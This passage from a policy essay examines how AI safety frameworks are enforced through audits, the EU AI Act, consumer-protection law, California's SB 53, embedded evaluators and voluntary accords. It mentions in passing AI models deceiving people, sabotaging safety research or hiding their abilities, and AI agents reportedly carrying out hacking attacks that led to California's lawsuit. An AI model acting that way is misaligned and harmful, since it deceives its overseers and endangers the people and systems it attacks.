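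- **What they see.** The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
- **Who pays.** The developer does, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- **What becomes public.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

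The auditor has to say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The audit could expose gaps between policy and practice, such as a safety officer who has no power to delay a launch, but it probably wouldn't expose a framework that does little for safety even if followed. An auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

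The European Union goes further on what a risk framework must contain. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risks can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

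A fine of up to 3% could cost the developer with $50 billion in revenue $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. That is large enough to change the decision in the cost model if the company expects the EU to impose it.

### Laws against misleading the public

A safety promise can have legal consequences even if no AI law required the company to make it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. California also bans "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices.

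Under these laws, self-reports are riskier for a company than pledges. A company that says "we tested this model for biological risks" when it didn't has made a false claim about the past. But a company that says "we will test our models" and later stops may have meant it at the time, so a prosecutor would find deception harder to prove. A company can also argue that customers chose its chatbot for price and quality and never read its safety framework.

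### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in the law's second month. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first with a "high" rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

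OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

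OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can "take on long-running tasks". That fits poorly with OpenAI's defence, although a model that works for hours while a user steers it can't necessarily work alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the framework. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

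The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit over that release is publicly known. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, or it may have had more urgent work. Outsiders spotted the possible breach within days because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card, but they could not settle what the framework meant.

California acted more forcefully after the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

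California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which are much older and broader legal grounds than SB 53. The state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If a court agrees, companies will have to be more careful about everything they say on safety, including outside their frameworks.

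The case could also make companies less candid. OpenAI's admission that it had missed warning signs helps a prosecutor argue that the attack was foreseeable. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise the company to admit less.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not build its next model without outside inspection.

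The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which is meant to keep the United States dominant in AI, as KSL reports. That second role gives him a reason not to slow down the companies his agency is investigating.

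The state laws could also lose their force. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

### Inspection by agreement

Companies have meanwhile promised outside checks that no law requires of them.

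**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a company for long periods, so they can see more than a finished model. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them "employee-like access," and Altman then backed the same for OpenAI. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

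METR has since reviewed internal data at Anthropic and published its findings. OpenAI has signed its agreements with four organisations and kept some control over what at least one of them can publish.

These evaluators can see much more than the readers of a system card, but they work at the company's invitation, no matter who pays them. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that evaluators hired by AI companies are vulnerable to undue pressure (KSL).

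**An industry standards body** would test models from several companies before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea by mid-September. In October, Google said only that it was collaborating "to establish norms", and Anthropic said only that it was discussing collaborations with industry groups.

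FINRA's members pay for it, but it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A body for AI developers would need similar powers to do more than publish advice, and it would have to use them. Responsible Care expelled nobody in its first decade. Elon Musk has suggested instead that rivals, including leading Chinese companies, test one another's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate, and few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

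**The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 is 308 words long and the least detailed of the three. It calls for internal controls and outside audits. Each company hires its own auditor by the end of December and presumably pays it.

Administration officials have since met with the signatories. But when the Associated Press asked how the government would monitor the companies, the White House did not directly answer, according to KSL. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser, pointed out that even the voluntary commitments of 2023 gave more specific guidelines for tests and reports. As Illinois' rules show, the accord's auditors would need access to unredacted documents, payment that doesn't depend on the result, and a report that the company has to publish. Without any of these, an auditor could meet the deadline but tell the public very little.

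Even a good inspection changes nothing if the company can ignore the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also requires agreed ways of measuring safety, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Mine inspection has all of these, and inspectors can also close a mine.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

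If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might break. They might replace "We will give testers four weeks" with "we will give testers appropriate access", which is easier to comply with because it promises less.

A larger fine gives a company more reason to keep its promises, but also more reason to water them down. A fine too small to do one is too small to do the other. Suppose a company thinks it has a 5% chance of missing a precise promise. With California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine is $50,000, which hardly justifies paying a lawyer to reword the promise. With a European fine of $1.5 billion, the expected fine is $75 million. Bad publicity from a lawsuit could create both incentives even if the fine is small.

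The evidence that fines have led companies to make vaguer or weaker commitments is suggestive at best. Much of the frameworks' vague wording and the weakened commitments that Stelling and colleagues found date from before SB 53 took effect, so fines can't be the main reason for either. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also added their clauses about competitors by April 2025, five months before California enacted the law.

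More recent events fit the objection better. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by choosing the narrower reading of its own framework, as one would expect once the broader reading could cost money. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though the reasons it gave, competition and feasibility, would have applied without the law.

A company can also separate its legal obligations from its voluntary goals. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The separation lets the company keep making ambitious promises, but it also makes them easier to withdraw. The voluntary policy is still partly subject to SB 53, whose ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

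The law has also led companies to promise more. Meta published a fuller framework shortly before a legal deadline, and a developer covered by California's SB 53 can no longer stay silent about internal use or outside assessors. Companies can most easily be vague when a law lets them decide what their commitments say, as SB 53 does. The EU's criteria leave less room for this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as very low because a company picks its own plan, can change it, and must only follow it and be honest about it.

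Supporters of regulation reply that a legal minimum protects the company that keeps its word. A company that pays for thorough tests and publishes the results is at a disadvantage if its rivals do neither, but not if the law requires all of them to do both. California's legislature noted in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough.

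In the two-company game from the discussion of Anthropic's policy, each company did better by continuing, whatever the other did. Suppose a law takes 1.5 points from any company that continues without the safeguard. If the other company pauses, a company now gets 2.5 points for continuing instead of 4, and 3 for pausing. If the other continues, it gets −0.5 for continuing and 0 for pausing. Both companies therefore pause without having to trust each other.

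SB 53, by contrast, penalises a company only for breaking its own framework. If A has promised to pause and B hasn't, A loses 1.5 points by continuing and B loses nothing. B therefore continues while A pauses, and A ends up with 0 points and B with 4. On this point the law puts the more careful company at a disadvantage and gives it a reason to copy its rival's weaker framework.

The reply is therefore right about duties that apply to everyone, such as publishing test results, reporting incidents and submitting to audits, but wrong about promises that each company can set as low as it likes. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would turn accepting embedded evaluators from a promise into a duty for every frontier developer. OpenAI supports the bill, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht. A company that has already agreed to let evaluators in has little to lose from such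 a law and would no longer have to worry about competitors that keep them out.
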